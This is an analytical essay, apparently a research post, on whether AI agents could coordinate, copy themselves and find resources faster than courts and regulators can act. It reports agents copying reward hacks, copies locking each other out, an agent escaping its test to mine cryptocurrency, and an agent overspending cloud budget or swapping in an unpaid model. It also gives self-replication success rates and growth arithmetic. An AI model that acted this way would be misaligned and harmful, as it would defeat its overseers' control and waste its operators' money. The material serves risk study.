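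Searching for security flaws is easier to divide among agents, and it matters more for the comparison with an attacking army. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects and found 266 flaws. Independent agents, each assigned an area, found 21 while using about a quarter as much text. Much of the difference arose because the cooperating agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. In the areas assigned to the independent agents, the two methods were about equally efficient. *s³* (2026) reports a similar pattern in exploration tasks, where fewer agents are needed to succeed if they communicate, but independent agents catch up once there are enough of them.

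### Agreement and imitation

Groups of AI agents can be slow to agree even though each agent writes quickly. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on a single number. Every agent could message every other, and none had any reason to prefer one number, yet the groups often failed, usually because they ran out of time or stalled. Larger groups failed more often. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), networks of 36 agents running open-source models reached consensus in only 165 of 2,160 games.

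Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found by contrast that agents discussing opinions typically converged, and that their disagreement shrank exponentially. Moving towards a similar opinion is easier than settling on exactly the same number, which may explain much of the conflict between the findings. The final opinion also depended far more on the topic and the models' own biases than on the agents' initial opinions, so some of the agreement probably existed before they exchanged any messages.

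Copies of one model are alike in ways that soldiers are not. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of a project. Copies that think alike may not need to consult each other, but they can also all make the same mistake. When Anthropic's agents shared a job queue and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Ghazan's relay horses were similarly overused until he made every user obtain his signature or seal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a milder case, where agents that saw the same success all chose the same service and left another idle.

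Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a decision where the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, while facts that were each known to only one agent pointed to the right one. With most models, groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Groups running Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, reached about 85%, so this weakness may not last. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tend to average expert and non-expert opinions, and do so more as they grow.

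Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so they could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. Working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats reduced the copying but did not stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats still copied it.

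Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, it had reached 30% of agents in networks where honest agents stayed silent and 12% in networks where they posted warnings. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

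The 94% may not hold in other settings. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and one kind of faulty test, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault every time instead of cheating. The cheating also largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. But cheating can start without a planted cheater. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a group of Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics in which one found a flaw in the system that checked their answers. Cheating followed, and other agents later objected, but Vaid notes that they had no tools to stop it from spreading. Parallel work is therefore only as reliable as the check on it, because a poor check rewards thousands of agents for the same trick.

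### Nobody's job

Most real work can't be checked automatically the way a proof checker checks a proof, so somebody has to take responsibility for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) asked a single agent, and then a team of one manager and eight coders, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

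With the model Mythos Preview, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Members of the team were less likely to test the finished system and more likely to ignore harm they noticed or leave it to someone else. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Across the models tested, differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for about 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

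The gap between teams and single agents varied widely by task. On a task to build a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation, the same model's team was only three points behind, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but earlier work by Anthropic on simulated companies also found that teams were more effective and less ethical than single agents.

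Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole system's safety, including the power to change any other agent's code, and to have the manager write the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

A defender also has to worry that agents on a team may stop raising the alarm, whereas a medieval king could at least hope for deserters. As training went on, Zarov and colleagues' agents kept refusing to join a simulated cyberattack, but the share of runs in which any of them reported it to the humans in charge fell from 77% to zero. This may be because the training had never rewarded reporting to outsiders.

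### One command or many owners

The Mongol columns of 1241 were hundreds of miles apart, but they served one khan and followed one plan. The Navier–Stokes agents also had one owner and one goal. Agents in ordinary use work for millions of people, and the evidence so far suggests they coordinate much less well.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested coordination among AI agents in 77 scenarios. In one set, between four and 16 researchers had jobs to run on a shared budget that was too small for all the jobs. When one Claude Opus 5 agent handled everyone's requests, it achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate agent, the group achieved 30% if the agents could exchange messages and 7% if they could not. Agents were also less likely to act in larger groups. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66% in groups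 of four to 10% in groups of 16.

Another set of scenarios, about group food orders and bookings, shows that fast message delivery can be of little help when agents act before reading their messages. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the key request, but the message was in the model's context when it committed in only 47% to 67% of cases. A rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% for just trying again.

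Giving agents conflicting orders can cause worse problems than giving them separate ones. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any copy about the others. The copies assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began shutting down each other's work and locking each other out. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. Copies of the same model will not necessarily cooperate, although the newest models are better at noticing that the conflict is a misunderstanding.

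In this respect, a large population of agents with different owners is more like Béla's lords, who each came from his own estate, than like the Mongols. This comparison is an inference, but it suggests that the number of agents is a poor measure of the danger. A few thousand agents under one operator, or with a common aim of their own, could act together in a way that millions of personal assistants could not.

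Defenders should not count on this disorder for long, because attackers could reduce it with simple remedies such as extra instructions or a leader. When Paliskara and colleagues had agents book urgent patients into a full clinic, three extra instructions raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for a single coordinator. On the shared-budget task, adding a leader who ranked jobs by value helped groups of four and eight agents outperform the coordinator, but groups of 16 still did not.

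## Whether AI agents can supply themselves

AI agents need chips, electricity, a network connection and usually money, however well they coordinate, and human organisations currently control the supply of all four. A Mongol army on the steppe grazed its ponies, so no enemy could stop it by withholding fodder.

### From the power station to the running model

An AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. To run it, an operator loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or the older A100. A much smaller program, the harness, passes instructions to the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The chips usually sit in a data centre that buys power from a utility, and a cloud company rents out the chips by the hour.

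Somebody can interrupt this chain at several points:

| What the agent needs | Who can withhold it | Effect of cutting it off |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chipmakers, governments that control exports | Slows growth over months or years, but installed chips keep working |
| Electricity | Utility, data centre operator | Stops everything in the building, including other customers' work |
| Rented machines | Cloud company | Stops the agents on one account |
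| Network access | Internet provider, data centre operator | Leaves the model running but unable to reach anything outside |
| A commercial model used over the internet | The AI company that runs it | Stops every agent using that account or model |
| Open weights, which anyone can download | Websites that host the file | Prevents new downloads, but existing copies still work |
| Money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | Stops the agent once its prepaid time runs out |

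Closing a cloud account is quick and harms nobody else, but the cloud company must know which account to close. Cutting the power requires less information but does far more damage.

An agent can avoid some of these controls. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents that could spread without copying a model's weights, which are very large files. Such an agent would be easy to move, but if it relied on a commercial model, the company running that model could still refuse its requests.

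### Taking other people's computers

The closest an agent can come to feeding itself as Mongol horses did by grazing is to break into computers and use them without paying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills this would take. The models in its first round could rent cloud machines and steal model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some services require and to set up copies that would last. By the third quarter of 2025, several of these skills had improved, though AISI saw this only in controlled, simplified settings. RepliBench also tests each skill separately, and a model that has all of them may still fail to use them in sequence.

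Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an agent could break into a second computer, install a model there and get it to answer requests. In runs where the agent did not refuse, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6% of the time.

None of these commercial models copied itself, because only their developers hold the weights. The models instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 19% of runs, and a smaller, newer Qwen model did so in 33%.

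Finding the model's files was harder than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but then had to hand the copying to a second agent, which found the files in only 26%. It also refused the task in 77 of 124 attempts, so refusals stopped more runs than failures did.

From a single prompt, the smaller Qwen model went on to make three successive copies of itself, on machines in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours 41 minutes. That is about 0.9 hours per copy. Whether such a population grows depends on how long each copy survives:

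new copies per copy = (hours before someone stops it ÷ hours per attempt) × success rate

If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a copy with a 33% success rate makes a new copy about every 2.7 hours. The population shrinks if defenders stop copies sooner than that on average, but if they take a full day, each copy makes about nine more.

This calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets. Air and colleagues provided every machine, gave each one a simple flaw and no other defences, and arranged for the agent to find the next one. Every target also had a chip powerful enough to run the model. An agent outside the laboratory would have to find badly protected machines with expensive chips, and the owners of such machines have good reason to monitor their use.

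Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile relaxed their rules on models that can replicate autonomously. Anthropic's safety policy originally required stronger safeguards for such models, but Air and colleagues note that the 2026 version no longer includes autonomous replication among the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI still studies the ability but no longer makes releases depend on it.

### Living on household devices

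Cheap household devices are far more common than data-centre chips, and many are badly secured. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be only months from spreading across devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In their simplified test, GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could carry out the whole process, reaching all eight simulated devices on a closed network in four of five trials. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that the researchers treat this result as an upper bound because they had left the devices open to entry.

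GLM-5.2 was installing a much smaller model, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese article about the study. So the best result here, like Opus 4.6's 81%, came from a strong model spreading a weaker one. Models with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to carry them out in sequence. Giving one of them access to a stronger model did not help, because it could not produce useful questions. Zhou and Freeman nevertheless expected models of this size to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

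The hardware is a more serious limit. The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 linked TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 400-token step would take about 17 minutes. Based on the number and length of their messages, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents averaged about 40 tokens a second, roughly a hundred times as fast.

Saxton got 13 tokens a second from a model with one billion parameters on a small home computer. The model followed simple rules well, but when Saxton asked for a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it tried to switch the light on anyway. For now, an agent running on such hardware has to be either very slow or not very capable. If it is slow, people can respond between its steps, and the comparison with the Mongols largely fails.

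Such an agent could still be hard to remove, because no single company could switch off all the devices it had spread to. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, once included more than two million. If an AI model started on one device, doubled its numbers every day and lost no copies, it would reach two million in three weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* that together the devices would have only about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

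Internet providers would have the best chance of stopping the spread, because large files would start moving between devices that normally have no contact. The same arithmetic applies as for the data-centre machines, but each copy takes a day or more. Providers would therefore have days to find an infected device before it replaces itself, while the defenders in the other experiment had less than three hours.

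### Renting and earning

An agent with access to someone's payment details can get much better hardware by renting it. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, reports that in May 2026 an agent assigned to scan a hobbyists' network rented five large cloud machines on its operator's account. Within 24 hours it had run up a bill of $6,531 for work that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. The operator had set no spending limit and had not required the agent to ask before renting.

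Paying its own way would be harder. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two H100s in the replication experiments. Rental prices vary a good deal, so suppose that an H100 costs $3 an hour:

2 chips × 24 hours × $3 = $144 a day

The leading open-weight models are larger. One that needed eight H100s would cost $576 a day to run, or about $17,000 a month. Several agents can share one loaded model, which lowers the cost per agent, but someone still has to pay the full amount.

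The best-known test of whether an agent can earn money is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. The shop made a profit with newer models and better tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems.

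This is progress, but a profitable office shop still earns far too little to pay for a large model. If it kept 20 cents of each dollar in sales, it would have to sell $720 of goods a day to cover even the two-chip model. The shop also paid no rent and had a building full of curious customers. Nobody appears to have shown an agent covering the full cost of its own hardware for months without human help.

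Companies already pay billions of dollars for work that AI models do, so a lack of saleable skills is probably not the main obstacle to agents supplying themselves. That money goes to the firms that own the models. To keep its earnings, an agent would need an account in its own name or a person willing to lend one. Identity checks, which the models in RepliBench struggled with, exist partly to prevent this.

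Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid some of those checks. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent, built by scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. But the agent did not have to rent the computers it used, so the case is weak evidence that an agent could support itself.

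### Living on an owner's supplies

Besides grazing their animals, the Mongols relied on tribute and captured stores, and the settlements near their relay stations bore most of the burden of the messenger service. An agent inside an AI company could similarly draw on the chips, power and network that the company has already paid for.

METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models, published an analysis in 2024 of "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that stay within their developers, namely those Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives that report's main conclusion, that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without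 anyone's knowledge.

An agent may seek more computing power simply to finish its task. Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, describes a test in which Opus 4.6 had to use an older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It reasoned that the scoring covered only the answers, searched for a free model online and used that instead. Developers routinely give agents a limited computing budget, and Wiblin considers this the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment.

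This route avoids most of the obstacles that stopped agents elsewhere. The agent doesn't have to earn anything or pass an identity check, and the machines are fast. But it runs in a building where one company controls almost every supply in the table and could stop it within minutes of finding it. Finding it might take much longer, since a few extra agents use very little of the company's computing power.

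### Supplies that people give willingly

An AI agent that people want to keep running does not need to steal or hide. This is the best reply to the argument that people can easily stop AI by cutting off its supplies, because even if they control every supply, they may not be willing to cut one off.

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, according to the investor research site Sacra. It made a small operating loss, so it spent slightly more, about $190 million a day, on developing, running and selling access to its models. The $144 a day that a runaway copy would have to find for itself is trivial by comparison. The companies also depend on their own products. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, according to Tom's Hardware, so switching it off would slow the engineers who might have to fix it.

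A reader who commented on that article pointed out that a person can still flip the main breaker at a data centre. This is true, and it settles whether people have the ability to shut a model down. Their willingness depends on the price and on how sure they are that something is wrong. Suppose Anthropic's managers think there is a 5% chance that some of their agents are doing serious harm, and that the only remedy is to stop everything for a day:

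$184 million ÷ 0.05 = $3.7 billion

If managers consider only lost revenue, they should stop when they expect the possible harm to exceed $3.7 billion. Counting customers' losses would raise the figure, perhaps by a lot. Even managers who do the right thing may spend hours or days arguing over the 5% while the agents keep working. A hospital or power company that relied on the same model for its daily work would presumably press them to wait.

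A company loses much less if it can stop only the agents that are causing trouble. It would lose almost nothing by closing one account, so managers could do it on suspicion alone. Knowing which agents to stop therefore makes people more willing to act as well as more able. A kill switch for a whole company, like the one members of Congress proposed in July 2026, does little to increase that willingness, because companies can already turn off their own machines.

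Dependence also protects AI in general more than any particular model. A firm that distrusts one company's model can often move its work to a competitor's, whereas a village near a Mongol relay station could not choose a different empire to pay. The ability to switch makes a shutdown less disruptive for society but possibly more costly for the company that orders it, since some customers would never return, and that alone might make the company hesitate.

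Governments can sometimes overrule that hesitation. The export controls that affected Anthropic in June 2026 show that public access to a profitable model can end almost at once. They are less reassuring about a model that a company uses only internally, because the public might not know the model exists.

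## How fast agents, courts and regulators act

The export controls of June 2026 took effect almost at once, whereas a legislature that must first write a new law may need five years. AI agents also vary widely in speed. A small model starts to reply in a third of a second, while the strongest models can spend most of an hour on a hard task. Any comparison therefore depends on which action is timed on each side, and people often choose the wrong one for AI.

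### What a chip's clock measures

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post from the days of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, explains why dividing an AI chip's clock rate by the firing rate of synapses is the wrong way to compare how fast AIs and people think. The chip ticks about a billion times a second and synapses typically fire 100 or fewer times a second, so this method wrongly suggests that an AI thinks at least ten million times as fast as a person.

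Almost nothing useful fits into one tick. On an A100, reading from the nearest memory cache takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. Language models consist largely of matrix multiplications, in which the chip combines two grids of numbers. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any of these, or more than 6,000 ticks, and about 100 microseconds for one large enough to use the chip efficiently. A typical model had around 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that had to happen one after the other:

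100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 0.02 seconds per token

A language model that takes 0.02 seconds to write each token produces 50 tokens a second. It can't write its tenth token before its ninth, because each token depends on all those before it. The chip can work on many users' requests during the same 0.02 seconds, but this doesn't make any user's answer arrive sooner.

The figure of 50 is now out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives 103 tokens a second for Anthropic's top-ranked model of November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, from earlier that year, gives 939 for the fastest model it lists, Mercury 2. At about three-quarters of a word per token, Fable 5.2 writes about 77 words a second. A quick typist manages about one word a second, according to a reply to the post on clock speeds,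 so Fable 5.2 is roughly 80 times faster and Mercury 2 about 700 times faster. Computers multiply long numbers ten billion or more times faster than people, according to the same reply.

The post concludes that models of its time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, partly because the brain performs about as many operations per second as an H100. This seems too strong, because someone trying to stop an agent cares how soon it finishes, and operations per second alone don't determine that. The post also doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, since their factor of 10,000 was about what physics would permit.

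In the comments, a hardware engineer goes much further and estimates that a machine with its own circuit for every connection in the model could run about a million times as fast as the brain, but would need roughly 300,000 times as much silicon. Another commenter objects that light would take too long to cross a chip that size, and the engineer replies that the machine would use thousands of smaller chips. Such machines could matter a great deal one day, but the agents that institutions face in 2026 write tens or hundreds of words a second.

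### From the first word to the finished task

A model also takes time to start responding. In July 2025 *Ultra Instinct*, a blog post by a developer at the robot maker 1X, put the delay before a chatbot's first token at about half a second. A chatbot could therefore react once or twice a second, while people in conversation react five to ten times.

Since then the quickest models have improved little, and the best ones have become much slower to answer. The lowest delay in Artificial Analysis' comparison is 0.35 seconds. Fable 5.2, the leading model of late 2026, takes almost four minutes to begin its answer at its highest effort setting, over 400 times as long as a chatbot took in mid-2025. It first works through the problem in writing, producing about 24,000 tokens if it writes at its usual speed. Users in a hurry can choose a lower setting or a smaller model, but the answers are usually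 worse.

Whole tasks take even longer. Artificial Analysis ranks models with an index that combines several tests, and Fable 5.2 takes 44.1 minutes and costs $26.54 on an average task in that index. It is the most capable model in the ranking and one of the slowest. Similarly, Mongol couriers travelled faster than the armies that took cities.

An agent may finish a task without producing usable work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. If a person has to check and repair the result, the time that takes is part of the agent's cycle time. This delay is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker may care less about polish than an employer does.

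An agent can be far faster than people at finding answers that are hard to find but easy to check. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had worked out, in under half an hour, the origin of the "seeds" behind widely used US cryptography standards based on elliptic curves. The National Security Agency had supplied these numbers without explanation, and some people suspected that they hid a backdoor. Claude found that they came from an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from a computer's clock. Human searchers had followed an agency employee's recollection that the numbers came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced Claude's result.

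The gap between half an hour and several years is a poor measure of thinking speed, because the people were looking in the wrong place. Trying joke phrases a hundred times as fast would not have helped them. Claude's advantage was mainly a better guess, which is closer to the advantage Kokotajlo attributes to the conquistadors than to the one the Mongols gained from spare horses.

### Courts

According to US federal court statistics, the median civil case in recent years has closed within about a year, usually through dismissal or settlement. The median case that reaches trial has taken roughly three years to get there. A lawsuit that raises a new question about AI is likely to be one of the slower cases, and if it settles, the court won't have resolved the question.

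In *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues that such delays have already influenced who will win. Whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text was an obvious question by the end of 2022. By one count, copyright holders and others have since filed 105 copyright suits against AI companies, and the question was still unsettled in May 2026.

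The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. By May 2026 the court record had more than 1,300 entries, and the case was still in the trial court with no end in sight. In the first months of 2026 the record grew from entry 1,082, a request that Microsoft produce certain output logs, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's annualised revenue more than doubled, from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

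While the judges wait, companies build on the assumption that training is lawful. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest more in 2026 than the smaller of the Argentine and Swedish economies produces in a year. Most of the open legal questions could reasonably be decided either way, so Wilf-Townsend expects judges to avoid the answer that would wreck an industry of that size. The only copyright ruling that had led to major liability for an AI company, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, fits this pattern. It led to a $1.5 billion settlement, but the judge based liability on piracy and did not find that training itself broke the law.

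The mechanism is plausible, but a single case can't demonstrate it, because the judge may simply have thought that training was lawful. Delay can also hurt AI companies, since a hospital that can't tell who would be liable for an AI tool's mistakes may decide not to buy one. Wilf-Townsend accepts this and thinks nobody can know in advance who will gain from a slow court.

These lawsuits are evidence of the pacing problem. They are too slow to stop an agent while it is misbehaving, and the delay also affects how easily people could stop one later, because each year without a ruling, more businesses come to depend on the models and switching them off becomes harder.

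Courts can act much faster on a narrower question. In 2026 the US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued and quickly won a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case. A judge can grant one without resolving the whole dispute, and mainly considers whether the plaintiff will probably win and would meanwhile suffer harm that a later judgment couldn't repair. Wilf-Townsend thinks that without the injunction, Anthropic would have kept suffering damage while the case slowly proceeded.

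An injunction still requires a plaintiff who knows about the harm and a defendant whom the judge can order to do something. If nobody has worked out whose agent caused the harm or where it runs, the judge has no one to name in the order.

### Legislatures and agencies

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, some to as late as December 2027 and others to August 2028.

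The Act's bans on a few practices applied from February 2025, and companies needed some notice before the more complicated duties began. But a rule drafted in 2021 and applied in 2027 has to govern products that its drafters did not have in mind.

Agencies can make rules without a new statute, but the process can still take years. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies, examined 16 of their rules and found that they had taken about four years on average. The fastest took about one year and the slowest nearly 14.

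California's newest regulations for driverless vehicles took less time than that average. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) invited comments on an informal draft until 14 October 2024 (California DMV, *DMV Seeks Input on California's First-Ever Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*). It published a formal proposal on 25 April 2025 (California DMV, 2025) and revised rules on 3 December, with 15 days for further comment (California DMV, *DMV Opens 15-Day Public Comment Period on Autonomous Heavy- and Light-Duty Vehicles*, 2025). The final version was approved on 28 April 2026, a year after the formal proposal and a year and a half after the first comment period closed.

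The federal courts have had trouble even making AI rules for themselves, including on AI evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving the effort, which has stalled over the burden on litigators, the slow pace of policymaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

### A licence already in force

In November 2026 California took Waymo's driverless taxis off its freeways within a week of an incident. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. The public learned of the order only on 17 November, according to Paoletto (2026)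 in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dates both incidents a few days later, which would make the response even faster.

The DMV could move fast because Waymo already needed its permission to drive. According to the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026), a company applying for a permit has to specify the conditions in which its cars are designed to operate. The company also needs approval before it expands the area they serve. The DMV found that the freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard" and narrowed the permission it had given, without needing a new law or a successful lawsuit.

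The regulations of April 2026 make such partial measures easier. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather among the restrictions the department may impose. A regulator that can only withdraw a whole permit may hesitate to do so. One company, Cruise, has had whole permits withdrawn, losing those for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo's taxis kept running on city streets, where a mistaken order would have done far more damage to the business.

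The order also changed who suffers from delay. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) explains that Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the freeways. If the review takes a long time, the company loses money and passengers take longer routes, but no driverless car enters a closure where people are working. Waymo also paused freeway rides in other states, where the DMV has no authority.

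Six days makes the response look faster than it was, however. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the company had stopped freeway rides that month to fix the problem. In June it filed a federal recall report that described more than a dozen such incursions. It resumed the rides in late July with updated software, but the cars drove into construction zones again. Since the first fix didn't work, it is fairer to count the response time from 18 May, which gives 177 days. Even then, the order only kept the cars away from the danger while Waymo looked for a better fix.

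The police officers on Interstate 280 responded fastest. *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* (Potter) describes how they closed the gap the taxi was edging towards, after which it rejoined the queue. The officers were on the spot and needed nobody's approval, like the Mongol commanders in Poland who turned south without waiting for instructions. The April regulations are meant to let officials act with similar speed from a distance. Local emergency officials can declare a closed zone electronically, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

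The table compares these times with Fable 5.2's average of 44 minutes per task.

| Response | Starts with | Ends with | Time | Tasks one agent could finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency zone in California | Official's message | Company directs its cars to leave | 2 minutes at most | None |
| Waymo freeway order | Incident on 5 November 2026 | Permit restriction | 6 days | About 200 |
| California vehicle regulations | Formal proposal | Adoption | 1 year | About 12,000 |
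| *New York Times* v. OpenAI | Lawsuit, end of 2023 | Still in the trial court in May 2026 | Over 2 years | About 28,000 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Proposal | Original date of application | Over 5 years | About 63,000 |

The longest times are the least informative about stopping an agent, because the regulations, the lawsuit and the AI Act concern what a whole industry may do, which is the pacing problem. The emergency zone and the freeway order are responses to particular machines. Their times differ by a factor of more than 4,000, although the same set of regulations covers both powers. Officials had made most of the decisions about the emergency zone before any emergency began.

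These counts assume one agent doing one task at a time. A thousand copies could finish 200,000 tasks in six days, though at Artificial Analysis' price that would cost more than $5 million. Many of the tasks would be harmless. Waymo gives over half a million rides a week, so its cars made several hundred thousand trips between the incident and the order, and the DMV was worried about only a few.

The Waymo order would be hard to copy for AI agents because most agents have no permit that a regulator could narrow. A person can rent a server and start an agent without asking any authority. Robotaxis are also easier for the public to observe. A passenger's video of the encounter on Interstate 280 drew more than 3.3 million views, whereas passers-by can't see an agent enter the wrong part of a computer network.

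### Supervising something that works faster than its supervisor

A user could in principle do the job of the police officers by watching the agent and stopping it when necessary. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) examines this idea through the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who knows more about the situation and may not want quite the same thing. Employers and clients usually deal with this by rewarding good work, monitoring it and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that all three remedies might fail with AI agents, which operate at unprecedented speed and scale and make decisions that people cannot interpret.

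Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user doesn't say which methods are acceptable, how often the agent should report back, or whether it may delegate parts of the work to other agents. With a human employee, many of these questions would come up in conversation during the first week, but an AI agent might have listed thousands of products by then.

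Some arithmetic shows how quickly direct supervision becomes impractical. Fable 5.2 writes about 77 words a second, and an adult reads perhaps four:

77 ÷ 4 ≈ 19 readers for each agent

Nineteen people would have to read without a break to keep up with one agent's output, and they would understand only some of it. A company with a thousand agents would need 19,000 readers, so in practice it would have to check samples, set alarms for particular actions or use other AI models to read the output.

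The alternative is to make the agent wait. If it needs a person's approval before each payment and the person takes ten minutes to reply, it can't make more than six payments an hour, however fast it writes. This works well while approvals are rare. A person who receives hundreds of requests a day will probably start approving them without much thought, and a competitor who skips the approvals will finish sooner.

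Fines and dismissal deter employees because they dislike losing money or work, but it isn't clear that anything comparable deters a model. The penalty therefore has to fall on a company or user who can change how the agent behaves, which is one reason Kolt includes liability among the principles that new legal and technical infrastructure should support. Liability can encourage a company to set a spending limit before it starts the agent, but a lawsuit is too slow to stop a purchase the agent is already making.

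Kolt's complaints about interpretation and speed need separate remedies. If nobody understands an agent's reasons, it is hard to supervise even when it acts slowly, and more time may not help much. A fast agent may be quite manageable if it keeps a clear record and its mistakes are easy to undo. Supervisors are worst off with an agent that is fast, opaque and able to do something irreversible.

### Delay that protects people

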